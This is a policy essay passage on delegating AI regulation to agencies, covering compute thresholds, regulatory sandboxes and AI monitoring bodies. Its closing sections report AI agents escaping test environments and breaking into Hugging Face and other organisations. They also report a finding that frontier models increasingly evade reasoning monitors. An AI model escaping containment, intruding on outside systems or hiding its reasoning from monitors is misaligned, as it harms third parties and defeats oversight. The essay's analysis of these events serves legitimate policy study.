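If the Secretary raised the threshold to 3 × 10^26 under the express draft, a critic could challenge the reasons for the change but not the authority to make it. If the Secretary set a threshold of 10^26 under the general draft, a developer whose two-year-old model was just above it could sue, arguing that the model was no longer one of the most capable. The court would have to decide for itself what "one of the most capable" meant, though the Secretary could argue that the power to make rules includes the power to define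 the term. Bullock and colleagues think such arguments may still succeed, but less often than before 2024. They also expect agencies to regulate more cautiously to avoid lawsuits.

Suppose someone uses 10^25 operations to train a model as capable as the best existing models. The express draft lets the Secretary lower the compute threshold but not replace it with a capability test. The general draft has no such restriction, and its wording plainly covers the new model. But if training such models with so little compute had become common, a capability test could bring a large part of the economy under regulation for the first time, and a court might demand clearer authorisation.

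Bullock and colleagues give a similar example in which the statute lets an agency set and update the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. They warn that even this might not be clear enough if the agency switched from compute to capabilities ten years later. A further sentence in the express draft would help:

> If training compute no longer identifies such models, the Secretary may replace it with a test of capability.

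But Congress can add this sentence only because people already expect compute to become a worse proxy. It can't name a measure that nobody has thought of. The major questions doctrine therefore makes an agency's discretion least secure when a development is both unforeseen and economically important, which is when discretion would be most useful. The EU's test is easier to meet on this point because it depends on whether the legislature made the main political choices, not on whether it foresaw each use of the power.

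### The democratic objection

Some critics think that agencies shouldn't have this power even where courts allow it. They argue that deciding who must follow a law is a political choice, so voters should be able to hold an elected official responsible for it. The appeals court that the Supreme Court reversed in *Consumers' Research* complained that delegation obscured whether Congress, the FCC or the private company was responsible for the charges. After Austria's defeat, EREF (2025), a renewable energy lobby group, called the ruling a "blank cheque for gas and nuclear". EREF's members compete with gas and nuclear power, but the worry is fair.

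One defense of delegation is that express criteria let the legislature make the important choice itself and leave the agency to apply it. This works if the criteria settle that choice. A law that told an agency to keep the threshold "up to date" would not settle it, because the agency would still have to choose whether the threshold should track the newest models or a fixed level of ability, and that choice determines the law's purpose. The AI Act mostly avoids this problem by tying its definition to the most advanced models.

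Legislators can also keep a veto. The European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, though the required majorities make this difficult. In the US, the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single chamber of Congress cannot veto an agency's decision, so Congress has to overturn it by passing a bill, which the president can veto. A legislative veto does not replace court review. In the case about patrols at sea, Parliament had not used its power to block the rules, but the Court of Justice still let it sue and then annulled them.

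Another safeguard is a duty to give reasons. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) applies lessons from American administrative law to a different problem, delegating decisions to AI systems. Judges often can't tell whether an expert agency is right, but they can check whether it considered the evidence, answered the public's comments, and gave its real reasons, not ones invented afterwards.

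The General Court reviews complex technical decisions in a similar way. It checks whether the Commission got its facts right and considered all the relevant evidence, and intervenes only if the Commission's assessment is clearly wrong. The court would probably annul a threshold based on a serious miscount of models, but would be unlikely to annul one merely because a stricter threshold would have been wiser.

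The replies seem strong enough to justify letting an agency adjust a number if the legislature has stated the number's purpose. They are weaker when an agency replaces the measure itself, since that can change the kind of company the law covers. They also do little to address an agency's failure to update an outdated number, which has been the EU's problem so far.

### Definitions that agencies can update

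Scholars at the Institute for Law & AI generally favour delegating the details to agencies. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock call for definitions that regulators can change faster than Congress can amend a statute. This is part of their plan to build up the government's ability to respond while placing few burdens on companies for now. Bullock and colleagues suggest combining a broad statutory definition, which has democratic legitimacy, with a detailed one that an agency can revise. They advise Congress to authorise the revisions explicitly. But if Congress delegates too much power, unelected officials will decide which models to regulate, and the courts may object.

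The history of American export controls gives some support to delegating the choice of measure as well as the limit. In the 1990s, the controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to Bullock and colleagues.

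Some definitions need less updating. An early draft of SB 1047 also covered any model reasonably expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have tracked a fixed level of ability without anyone having to update a number, though somebody would still have had to judge which models qualified. The law could also regulate models because they are unfamiliar. Under American chemicals law, a substance counts as new if it isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. Models could similarly leave the frontier category once regulators understood them, but an agency would have to decide when it understood a model well enough.

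One definition may also not suit every rule. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, commend California's experts for recognising that different policies need different criteria for inclusion. A rule on discrimination, for instance, concerns different systems from a rule on the most dangerous models. Separate criteria make delegation easier to defend, because a regulator can change the threshold for one duty without changing who must follow the others.

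The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that an agency could easily update criteria based on models, and proposes regulating the large companies that develop them instead. American procedure gives some grounds for this doubt. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. Moving from proposal to final rule can take several months to several years, and White House review typically adds several months for economically significant rules. If a change took 18 months while the compute used for the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year, that compute would be 8 to 11 times higher by the end.

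Congress can speed up rulemaking by setting a deadline for the final rule or by shortening or waiving the comment period. Agencies can also skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. But public comment is one of the safeguards against the misuse of delegated power. A reasonable compromise might be to use a short procedure for changing a threshold's value under criteria Congress has set, and the full procedure for replacing the measure it is based on.

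## Regulatory sandboxes

An agency that can change a rule still has to find out whether the rule works, and it can learn some of this by supervising companies' tests in a regulatory sandbox. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, opened the first one in 2016. Sandboxes are mostly relevant to the fourth premise of the argument for delegation, which includes the claim that a delegated body will notice errors in its rules sooner than a legislature would. A regulator that watches a company trying to comply may see a problem before the product reaches the public.

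### Testing, waivers and experiments

People use the word for three different arrangements.

Supervised testing leaves the law unchanged. The company gets advice and perhaps some protection from penalties, and the regulator sees how existing rules fit a new product. The EU AI Act's sandboxes work this way.

A regulator can grant selected companies a temporary waiver from a rule. In August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court, which regulates the state's lawyers, began letting some firms owned by non-lawyers provide legal services, such as filling in marriage and immigration forms. Nabil counted more than 30 admissions.

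A policy experiment also changes the rule for some people, but keeps a comparison group so that researchers can measure the effect. In 2017 and 2018, for instance, Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people a basic income and compared them with others who stayed on ordinary benefits.

These differences matter in judging claims that a sandbox will improve the rules. Supervised testing can show that a rule is unclear or impossible to satisfy, but not what would happen without it, because every company in the test still has to follow it. A waiver gives some idea of what would happen without the rule, but only for the companies that receive one, and they are rarely typical. An experiment with random assignment can measure the rule's effect. None of the AI schemes described below uses random assignment.

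On 4 December 2026, EU governments adopted a non-binding recommendation under which sandboxes may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). It applies to areas that EU sandbox rules don't yet cover, so it seems to leave the AI Act's scheme unchanged. The Commission argued for it partly on the grounds that sandboxes show authorities which rules may need review (reproduced on Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law).

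### How the AI Act's sandboxes work

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 58* reproduce the two main provisions as amended. A company goes through the scheme like this:

1. **Entry.** The company applies to a national authority, which must answer within three months. Small companies pay nothing, apart from exceptional costs.
2. **Sandbox plan.** The company and the authority agree on a document that sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods of the test.
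3. **Supervision.** The authority advises the company and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The test may involve real users. If the system handles personal data, the data protection authority takes part too. The national authority can suspend the test, or end the company's participation if nothing can adequately reduce the risk.
4. **Exit report.** The authority writes up what the company did and what both sides learned. The company can use the report to help show that it complies with the Act, and the bodies that check compliance must take it "positively into account".
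5. **Fines.** A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the Act during the test. The protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them helped to supervise the system and gave guidance.
6. **Liability.** The company still has to compensate anyone whom the test harms.

The scheme protects companies from the state but not from lawsuits by the people they test on. A hospital patient whom an experimental system misdiagnoses, for example, can still sue under the ordinary rules. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) cites critics who argue that this liability may deter developers from joining. They may be right, but removing it would shift the losses to patients, who gain much less from the experiment than the developer does.

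Each authority must report yearly to the AI Office and to the AI Board of national representatives on incidents, lessons and, where relevant, possible revisions of the Act. It must publish the report or a summary. The Commission must take the reports into account "where appropriate", but it need not respond to their recommendations.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

Each member state was supposed to have a sandbox running, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus came into force six days before that deadline and postponed it to 2 August 2027.

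Most countries were far from ready to run a sandbox. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and sixteen had not announced any plans. In May 2026, The Regulatory Review still counted only one in operation. The common rules were also late. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 and was still working out the details in May 2026.

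Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. That December the Spanish AI authority, AESIA, used lessons from the sandbox to publish guidelines on complying with the EU AI Act. Companies that did not take part can also use the guidelines, which is a small example of what sandboxes are supposed to do.

The European Parliament and Council also allowed the AI Office to run an EU-wide sandbox for the AI systems it supervises. These are mainly systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Small and medium-sized companies would get priority, which seems odd because few small companies train their own general-purpose models and none runs a very large platform.

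The amendments also made it easier to test outside a sandbox. Companies could already test many high-risk systems in real-world conditions on their own. Now they can do so for AI in a wider range of regulated products, and governments may set up testing frameworks for AI in products such as vehicles and aircraft. A company that only wants data from real users may have little reason to join a sandbox, though it would miss out on the guidance and the protection from fines.

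The new timetable leaves little time to learn from the sandboxes. The main high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, companies will have four months to use it before they must comply. During those months, the protection from fines is worth little to a company with a high-risk system, because the main rules it could be fined for breaking don't yet apply. The country's first yearly report would be due no earlier than August 2028, the month the Commission must finish its review of the high-risk areas. In practice, that review will have to rely on sandboxes in Spain and any other countries that open theirs well before the deadline.

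### The evidence from finance

Finance has the longest record with regulatory sandboxes. The FCA's sandbox combines supervised testing with lighter permission to trade. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a panel of senior decision-makers considers each full application, usually within 8 to 12 weeks, and firms cannot appeal the decision. A successful applicant that needs a licence can get a restricted one for the test.

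The FCA reports that applications to its sandbox and a related advice service rose 49% in 2025, and that AI was among the technologies applicants used most.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study. Firms entered the UK sandbox in groups at different times, so the researchers could compare funding changes at firms that had entered with those at firms that had not. After entry, firms raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. If that increase is relative, a firm with a 10% chance of raising capital would then have a 15% chance. Entry also had a significant positive effect on survival and patenting.

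This design is much better than simply comparing firms the FCA picked with firms it didn't. Each firm serves partly as its own control, so a firm that was always better at raising money doesn't distort the result. But the estimate would still be too high if the FCA tended to pick firms that were about to raise more money anyway.

Survival figures in the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes* show the problem more plainly. About 80% of the firms that the FCA accepted were still operating, compared with 57% of those it rejected. The FCA accepted only 153 of 443 applications, or about 35%, in its first six cohorts from 2016 to 2020, according to figures it released under freedom-of-information law (FCA, 2026).

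Selection alone could produce the gap in survival between accepted and rejected firms. Suppose the sandbox has no effect, and 90% of strong firms and 50% of weak ones survive. If three-quarters of accepted firms and about one in six rejected firms are strong, then 80% of accepted firms and 57% of rejected firms survive. A panel of experienced regulators could plausibly sort firms that well. Cornelli and colleagues' result makes it less likely that selection explains the whole gap, but we can't tell from the raw figures how much of it the sandbox caused.

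Investors may also have been responding to the FCA's approval more than to anything firms learned in the test. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), who studied whether taking part helps firms raise money and grow, quote a Deloitte report in which firms said acceptance made them more credible to investors and customers. That credibility benefits start-ups, but it is a side effect for a regulator trying to learn about its rules.

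The main limitation of these studies is that they measure how the firms did, not whether the FCA's rules improved, whether customers were better protected, or whether the FCA learned anything it could not have learned by asking. To study that, researchers would have to list the changes to rules and guidance that resulted from sandbox tests, then check whether the changes lasted and whether regulators without sandboxes made them later. A sandbox could score highly on capital raised even if its regulator learned nothing. If a test exposed a dangerous product, the sandbox would score badly because the company would probably close.

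### AI schemes in the United States and Britain

American states and the British government have mostly favoured waivers for AI.

| Scheme | What it offers | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI Learning Laboratory | Agreements that relax state rules or penalties for one company | 12 months, extendable once | Operating since 2024 |
| Texas's sandbox, under its Responsible AI Governance Act | Waivers of some state laws and licences | 36 months, extendable | In law since 1 January 2026 |
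| Federal SANDBOX Act | Waivers of federal regulations, coordinated by the White House science office | Two years, renewable up to ten in total | A Senate bill from September 2025 |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Rules that regulators switch off or adjust for a test | To be decided | A government proposal from October 2025 |

Utah's scheme is the most developed. The state's AI office combines its agreements with studies of particular subjects, beginning with mental health. One early agreement covered ElizaChat, an app meant to support teenagers' mental health. In 2025 legislators drew on the office's work to pass a law on mental health chatbots. Among other things, the law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human and restricts the sale of users' data. The sandbox therefore contributed to new restrictions, which is some evidence that waivers are not just a route to deregulation.

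In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the AI can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one. This is a sensible way to build trust, but 250 is a small sample for detecting rare errors. If doctors found no serious mistakes in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (at the 95% confidence level). At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious mistakes.

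The law behind the Utah scheme also has a sunset clause. It was due to expire in May 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027. Before then, they will have to decide whether the office's work is worth continuing.

Texas's version is broader and newer. Its Department of Information Resources runs the sandbox. Companies must report to the department every quarter, and the department must report to the legislature every year with any changes it recommends. The attorney general cannot take action over a law that the department has waived, but the department cannot waive the Act's own bans, such as the one on AI designed to encourage self-harm.

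Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would require the White House to report to Congress each year on which waived rules it should change. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Its temporary waivers of AI rules could last ten years, long enough for a company to build its whole business around them, which is the entrenchment that worried Collingridge.

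The British government asked for evidence on the AI Growth Lab until January 2026. It suggested starting with areas such as healthcare, transport and professional services, and left open whether the government or individual regulators would run the tests. The government would need Parliament's permission to suspend statutory rules.

### Criticisms and replies

*Regulators choose which firms take part in a sandbox.* The results are therefore hard to apply to other firms. A rule often exists to restrain careless companies, but those companies don't apply to be watched, and regulators wouldn't accept them if they did. If twenty careful firms cause no harm under a waiver, regulators learn little about what would happen if they removed the rule for all firms.

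One reply is that regulators with more applicants than places could accept the clearly good applications, reject the clearly bad ones, and draw lots for the remaining places. The firms that lost the draw would make a fair comparison group at almost no extra cost. Officials may not like telling a company that it lost a lottery, but the FCA already rejects most applicants without letting them appeal.

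*Regulators may become too close to the firms.* An authority that picks a company, advises it for a year and writes its exit report has a stake in its success. The AI Act slightly encourages this by telling authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation". Critics cited in The Regulatory Review also worry that a sandbox gives products a façade of legitimacy.

Publishing sandbox results would help, especially when they are bad. But under the AI Act, an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, and they have the least reason to agree when the results are bad. The yearly reports partly address this because they must include incidents. CybeRights (2026), a policy note on sandboxes, treats failure cases as central to the evidence. A legislature could reasonably require companies to consent to publication, with trade secrets removed,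 before they enter a sandbox.

Marcelin warns that AI providers might deliberately choose sandboxes in less strict countries. Article 58 could make this worse, because participation in one country's sandbox must carry the same legal effects throughout the EU. Common rules should reduce the differences between countries, but they can't equalise budgets or expertise, and an authority with two staff is likely to be lenient even if it doesn't intend to be.

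*Waivers can end without anyone learning anything.* If a company avoids a rule for three years and then gets an extension without being tested, the waiver was just a favour. Reports to the legislature, as in Texas, make this less likely, but it would help more to require the regulator to write down beforehand what results would justify changing the rule or ending the waiver. Otherwise, if nothing goes wrong during the test, the rule's opponents will call it a success and its supporters will say it was too small.

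*The schemes are small.* The 12 systems in Spain's sandbox are a tiny fraction of the high-risk systems that companies will sell in Europe. One company can be enough to show a regulator that two legal duties contradict each other or that nobody can understand a form, but detecting rare harms takes many more users than a sandbox is likely to have.

### What a sandbox can reveal

Of the five kinds of surprise described earlier, a sandbox is best at revealing unplanned failures and, to a lesser extent, new uses. It may also reveal an unexpected ability if somebody happens to try the right thing. It is unlikely to show that training compute has stopped tracking capability, because that requires comparing many models. It is nearly useless for predicting a change in the pace of AI progress, which depends on what developers around the world do.

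A hiring tool that ranks job applications is high-risk under the AI Act and suits a sandbox well. The company knows what the tool is for, the people it affects are easy to identify, and an employer can keep human recruiters in charge during the test.

Suppose the tool shortlists 20% of men and 16% of women with similar qualifications. In a test with 1,000 of each, this gap would be about 2.3 times its standard error, so the authority would have good reason to think it was real. With only 100 of each, chance alone could easily produce the gap. The authority should therefore specify in the sandbox plan how many applicants to test, before the company has a reason to argue that a small test was enough.

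Watching recruiters use the tool might reveal problems that don't show up in statistics on it. For example, recruiters might accept its ranking without reading the applications, even though the Act requires human oversight. The authority would then have learned about the rule as well as the product, and might recommend that the guidance specify how long a reviewer should spend on each application.

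Some effects would still not appear in a sandbox. Applicants may learn to tailor their applications to the tool, but only after it has been widely used for some time. If most employers in a city bought the same tool, one person could be rejected by all of them for the same bad reason, and a test with one employer would not reveal this.

Before a developer releases a chatbot built on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office could admit it to an EU-level sandbox. The model might have a dangerous ability that appears in about one request in a million, perhaps because it takes an unusual combination of instructions. If 1,000 testers made 50 requests each, the chance that any of them would come across it would be about 5%. After release, a million people making ten requests a day would come across it about ten times a day.

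More testers would help, but wide release also changes what people do with the model. They connect it to other software, share tricks for getting around its safeguards, and use it for purposes the sandbox plan didn't include. People testing only GPT-3, for example, would not have found the back door in AI Dungeon, because the back door was in the game, which another company had built on the model.

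A sandbox also cannot easily continue once the public has the product. The AI Act's sandboxes are for systems that are not yet on the market, and the Commission's draft rules kept that limit. A developer could instead release a model in stages and be required to get the regulator's agreement before each increase in the number of users, much as doctors in Utah check the first 250 renewals of each class of drug. Staged release would catch more problems than a closed test, but it would work only while the developer could still withdraw the model, so it would not help with models whose parameters anyone can download.

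Experts who deliberately search for dangerous abilities, as public testing institutes do, are more likely than ordinary testers to find a one-in-a-million ability. If they miss one, regulators depend on learning about it after release. The AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems once they are on sale, and the Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans. The hiring tool would need such a plan, but a general-purpose chatbot normally would not, though the developer of a systemic-risk model must report serious incidents.

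## Standing bodies that monitor AI

A standing monitoring body keeps watching a product after it goes on sale, which is when a sandbox test ends. The effectiveness of such bodies matters most for the fourth premise of the argument for delegation, that a delegated body will notice and correct errors sooner than a legislature would, and at least as well.

That premise involves three jobs. Someone has to find out what is happening, through tests, incident reports or access to a company's records. Someone has to judge whether it matters, and someone has to act, by changing a rule or making a company change what it does. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would work only about half the time.

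### What five bodies can do

| Body | Seeing | Judging | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access to models | Its own staff and outside experts | The Commission can order changes, withdraw a model or impose fines |
| EU scientific panel | Can ask the Commission to demand documents | Independent experts | Can alert the AI Office, which decides what to do |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models by agreement with developers | Its own researchers | Advises governments and developers |
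| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models by agreement with developers | Federal standards staff | Advises governments and developers |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives compulsory incident reports | Summarises reports, with no testing role | The attorney general can seek penalties |

The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models for the Commission. The powers that came into effect on 2 August 2026, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists for readers of the Chinese business outlet Yicai, form a ladder:

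- **Information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand a developer's technical documents and anything else it needs to check compliance.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office can test the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or for the source code, and it can appoint outside experts. It must consult the AI Board of national representatives first.
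- **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask a developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.
- **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses a request for information can be fined for that alone, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out.

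The scientific panel, which has up to 60 independent experts, can start this process with a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can send one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons for the suspicion. The panel is well placed to judge these matters, but the Commission decides whether to use its powers in response.

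*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people in July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that two months later The New York Times counted about 40 people in the office's safety unit. These seem to be the same unit, and the closeness of the figures suggests the count is about right. The whole AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission. The unit can also hire contractors, and in 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical work on AI safety. Still, if Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 77 models above the training threshold by the end of 2026 is right, the unit will have about two models for each member of staff.

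The UK's institute has more resources but less power. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator. In 2025 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Developers voluntarily let it test their models before release, and it cannot stop a release if it finds something alarming.

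The American centre, known as CAISI, is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and changed its name in June 2025, when the Commerce Department described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Congress allotted it up to $10 million in 2024, a fraction of its British counterpart's budget. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to give it access to new models before and after release.

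California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires and earthquakes, monitors AI only through the reports that developers must send it. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). The office will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 1 January 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company that makes $500 million and about 0.003% for one that makes $30 billion. The EU's maximum fine for the larger company would be $900 million.

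### Who learned of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff saw models escaping from their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

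The public knew about the breach by 22 July, when Alspach (2026) described OpenAI's acknowledgement in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*. The FBI declined to comment the next day (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). It is less clear when European regulators found out. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, but Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also disclosed it to the AI Office. Both could be true if OpenAI privately notified the Office when it published the post or afterwards.

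Even Hugging Face, the victim, depended on OpenAI for the facts. It asked for the agents' full execution traces, the step-by-step record of what they had done, but as of 27 July OpenAI had not agreed to hand them over (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*).

Other incidents from the same months came out in various ways, several of them listed in ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026):

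| What happened | When | How outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test | May | Google confirmed it in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked |
| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | The prime minister announced it in September, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive |
| OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki | Spring | The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report |
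| Agents that seemed to come from OpenAI tried to hack a US Education Department site | Not given | Transluce, an independent research lab, found it |

The public accounts credit these discoveries to companies, a newspaper and a private lab, and none to a government monitor. In the two cases with clear dates, the news took about three or four months to get out. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had been too slow. These are only a handful of incidents, and monitors may have caught others that nobody has made public. But they count against the fourth premise's assumption that a delegated body will notice problems.

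### What counts as a serious incident

Compulsory reporting is meant to fix this, but it only works if the law covers the incident. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, thought the wiki takeover hardly fitted any of these categories, but OpenAI reported it anyway.

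In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* first reported the omission, which may have been legal because the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

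California has the same difficulty. Its critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and deceptive behaviour by a model that subverts its developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, and it is arguable whether escaping from a test counts as deception. The breach may therefore not have been reportable in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

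The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed in 2025, goes further than the Act. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. It also makes "near misses", a category that isn't in the Act, a reason to reassess a company's safety measures. Signatories agree that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make them more willing to report doubtful cases. Near misses, such as OpenAI's in late May, are probably more useful than disasters to a body that wants to fix a rule in time.

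The Act also generally exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover trials in real-world conditions, but the Act defines those as tests of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. But in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI mainly blamed a more capable model that it used only internally. Herbosch argues that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Lawyers quoted in other coverage think the exemption puts testing out of the AI Office's reach, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports similar doubts among legal experts.

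### From seeing to acting

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began and about a month after it became public that the companies' models had got into three outside organisations during tests. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, describes the Office's approach before then as very cooperative. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient before sending the formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

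Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the AI Office could open formal proceedings that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

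If the proceedings open in December, the AI Office will have taken a little under five months to go from the public disclosure to its first formal case. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called enforcement "not on the level" he would like. Five months is slow when a model can break into a company during a test, but it is faster than most legislation and reasonable for a small unit that got its powers only in August and must build a case that will survive in court.

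The premise is about correcting rules, though, and opening a case does not do that. If the AI Office concludes that the research exemption is too wide, it cannot narrow it. The exemption and the definition of a serious incident are in the Act itself, and the Commission has no delegated power to change either. The Commission could publish guidelines that read the exemption narrowly, but a court might reject that reading. Otherwise, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

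### When the government can only ask

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. The companies had found weaknesses in cryptography and told the government about them.

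Seeing worked well here, but only because the companies chose to share what they had found. Judging probably worked too, since few organisations understand codes better than the NSA. Acting was the weak step. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

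The reports describe a request, and it is hard to see what law could have supported an order. The American government can classify information that it owns or controls, put a secrecy order on a patent application, and use export rules to restrict the transfer of some unpublished technical data to foreigners. None of these is a general power to stop a private company's research. The NSA faced the same problem when academic cryptography grew rapidly in the 1970s. The result was a voluntary arrangement, recommended in 1981 by a study group of academics and officials, in which researchers could send papers to the agency before publication.

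So the NSA's influence depended on the companies' goodwill and on whatever consequences they feared from refusing. The companies did take some precautions, and perhaps a legal power would have achieved little more. It could also have done harm. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research because discoveries are unlikely to stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, an agency that could order a pause might have stopped the people best placed to repair the weaknesses. The fourth premise requires the delegated body to do no worse than the legislature, which is hard to check when that body judges in secret.

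### What monitors can detect

Both cases involved events that somebody noticed. How much monitors miss is harder to estimate, but two assessments from late 2026 give some idea.

One way to monitor a reasoning model is to read the text it writes as it works through a problem. If the model writes that it plans to get around a restriction, a person or another model can step in. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this method is getting less reliable. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace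 visible reasoning.

These tests measure what models can do when instructed, not how often they do it unprompted. But in the Hugging Face breach, nobody had told the models to attack the company. The Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November about reports that new models are harder to monitor, so at least two public bodies saw the same trend.

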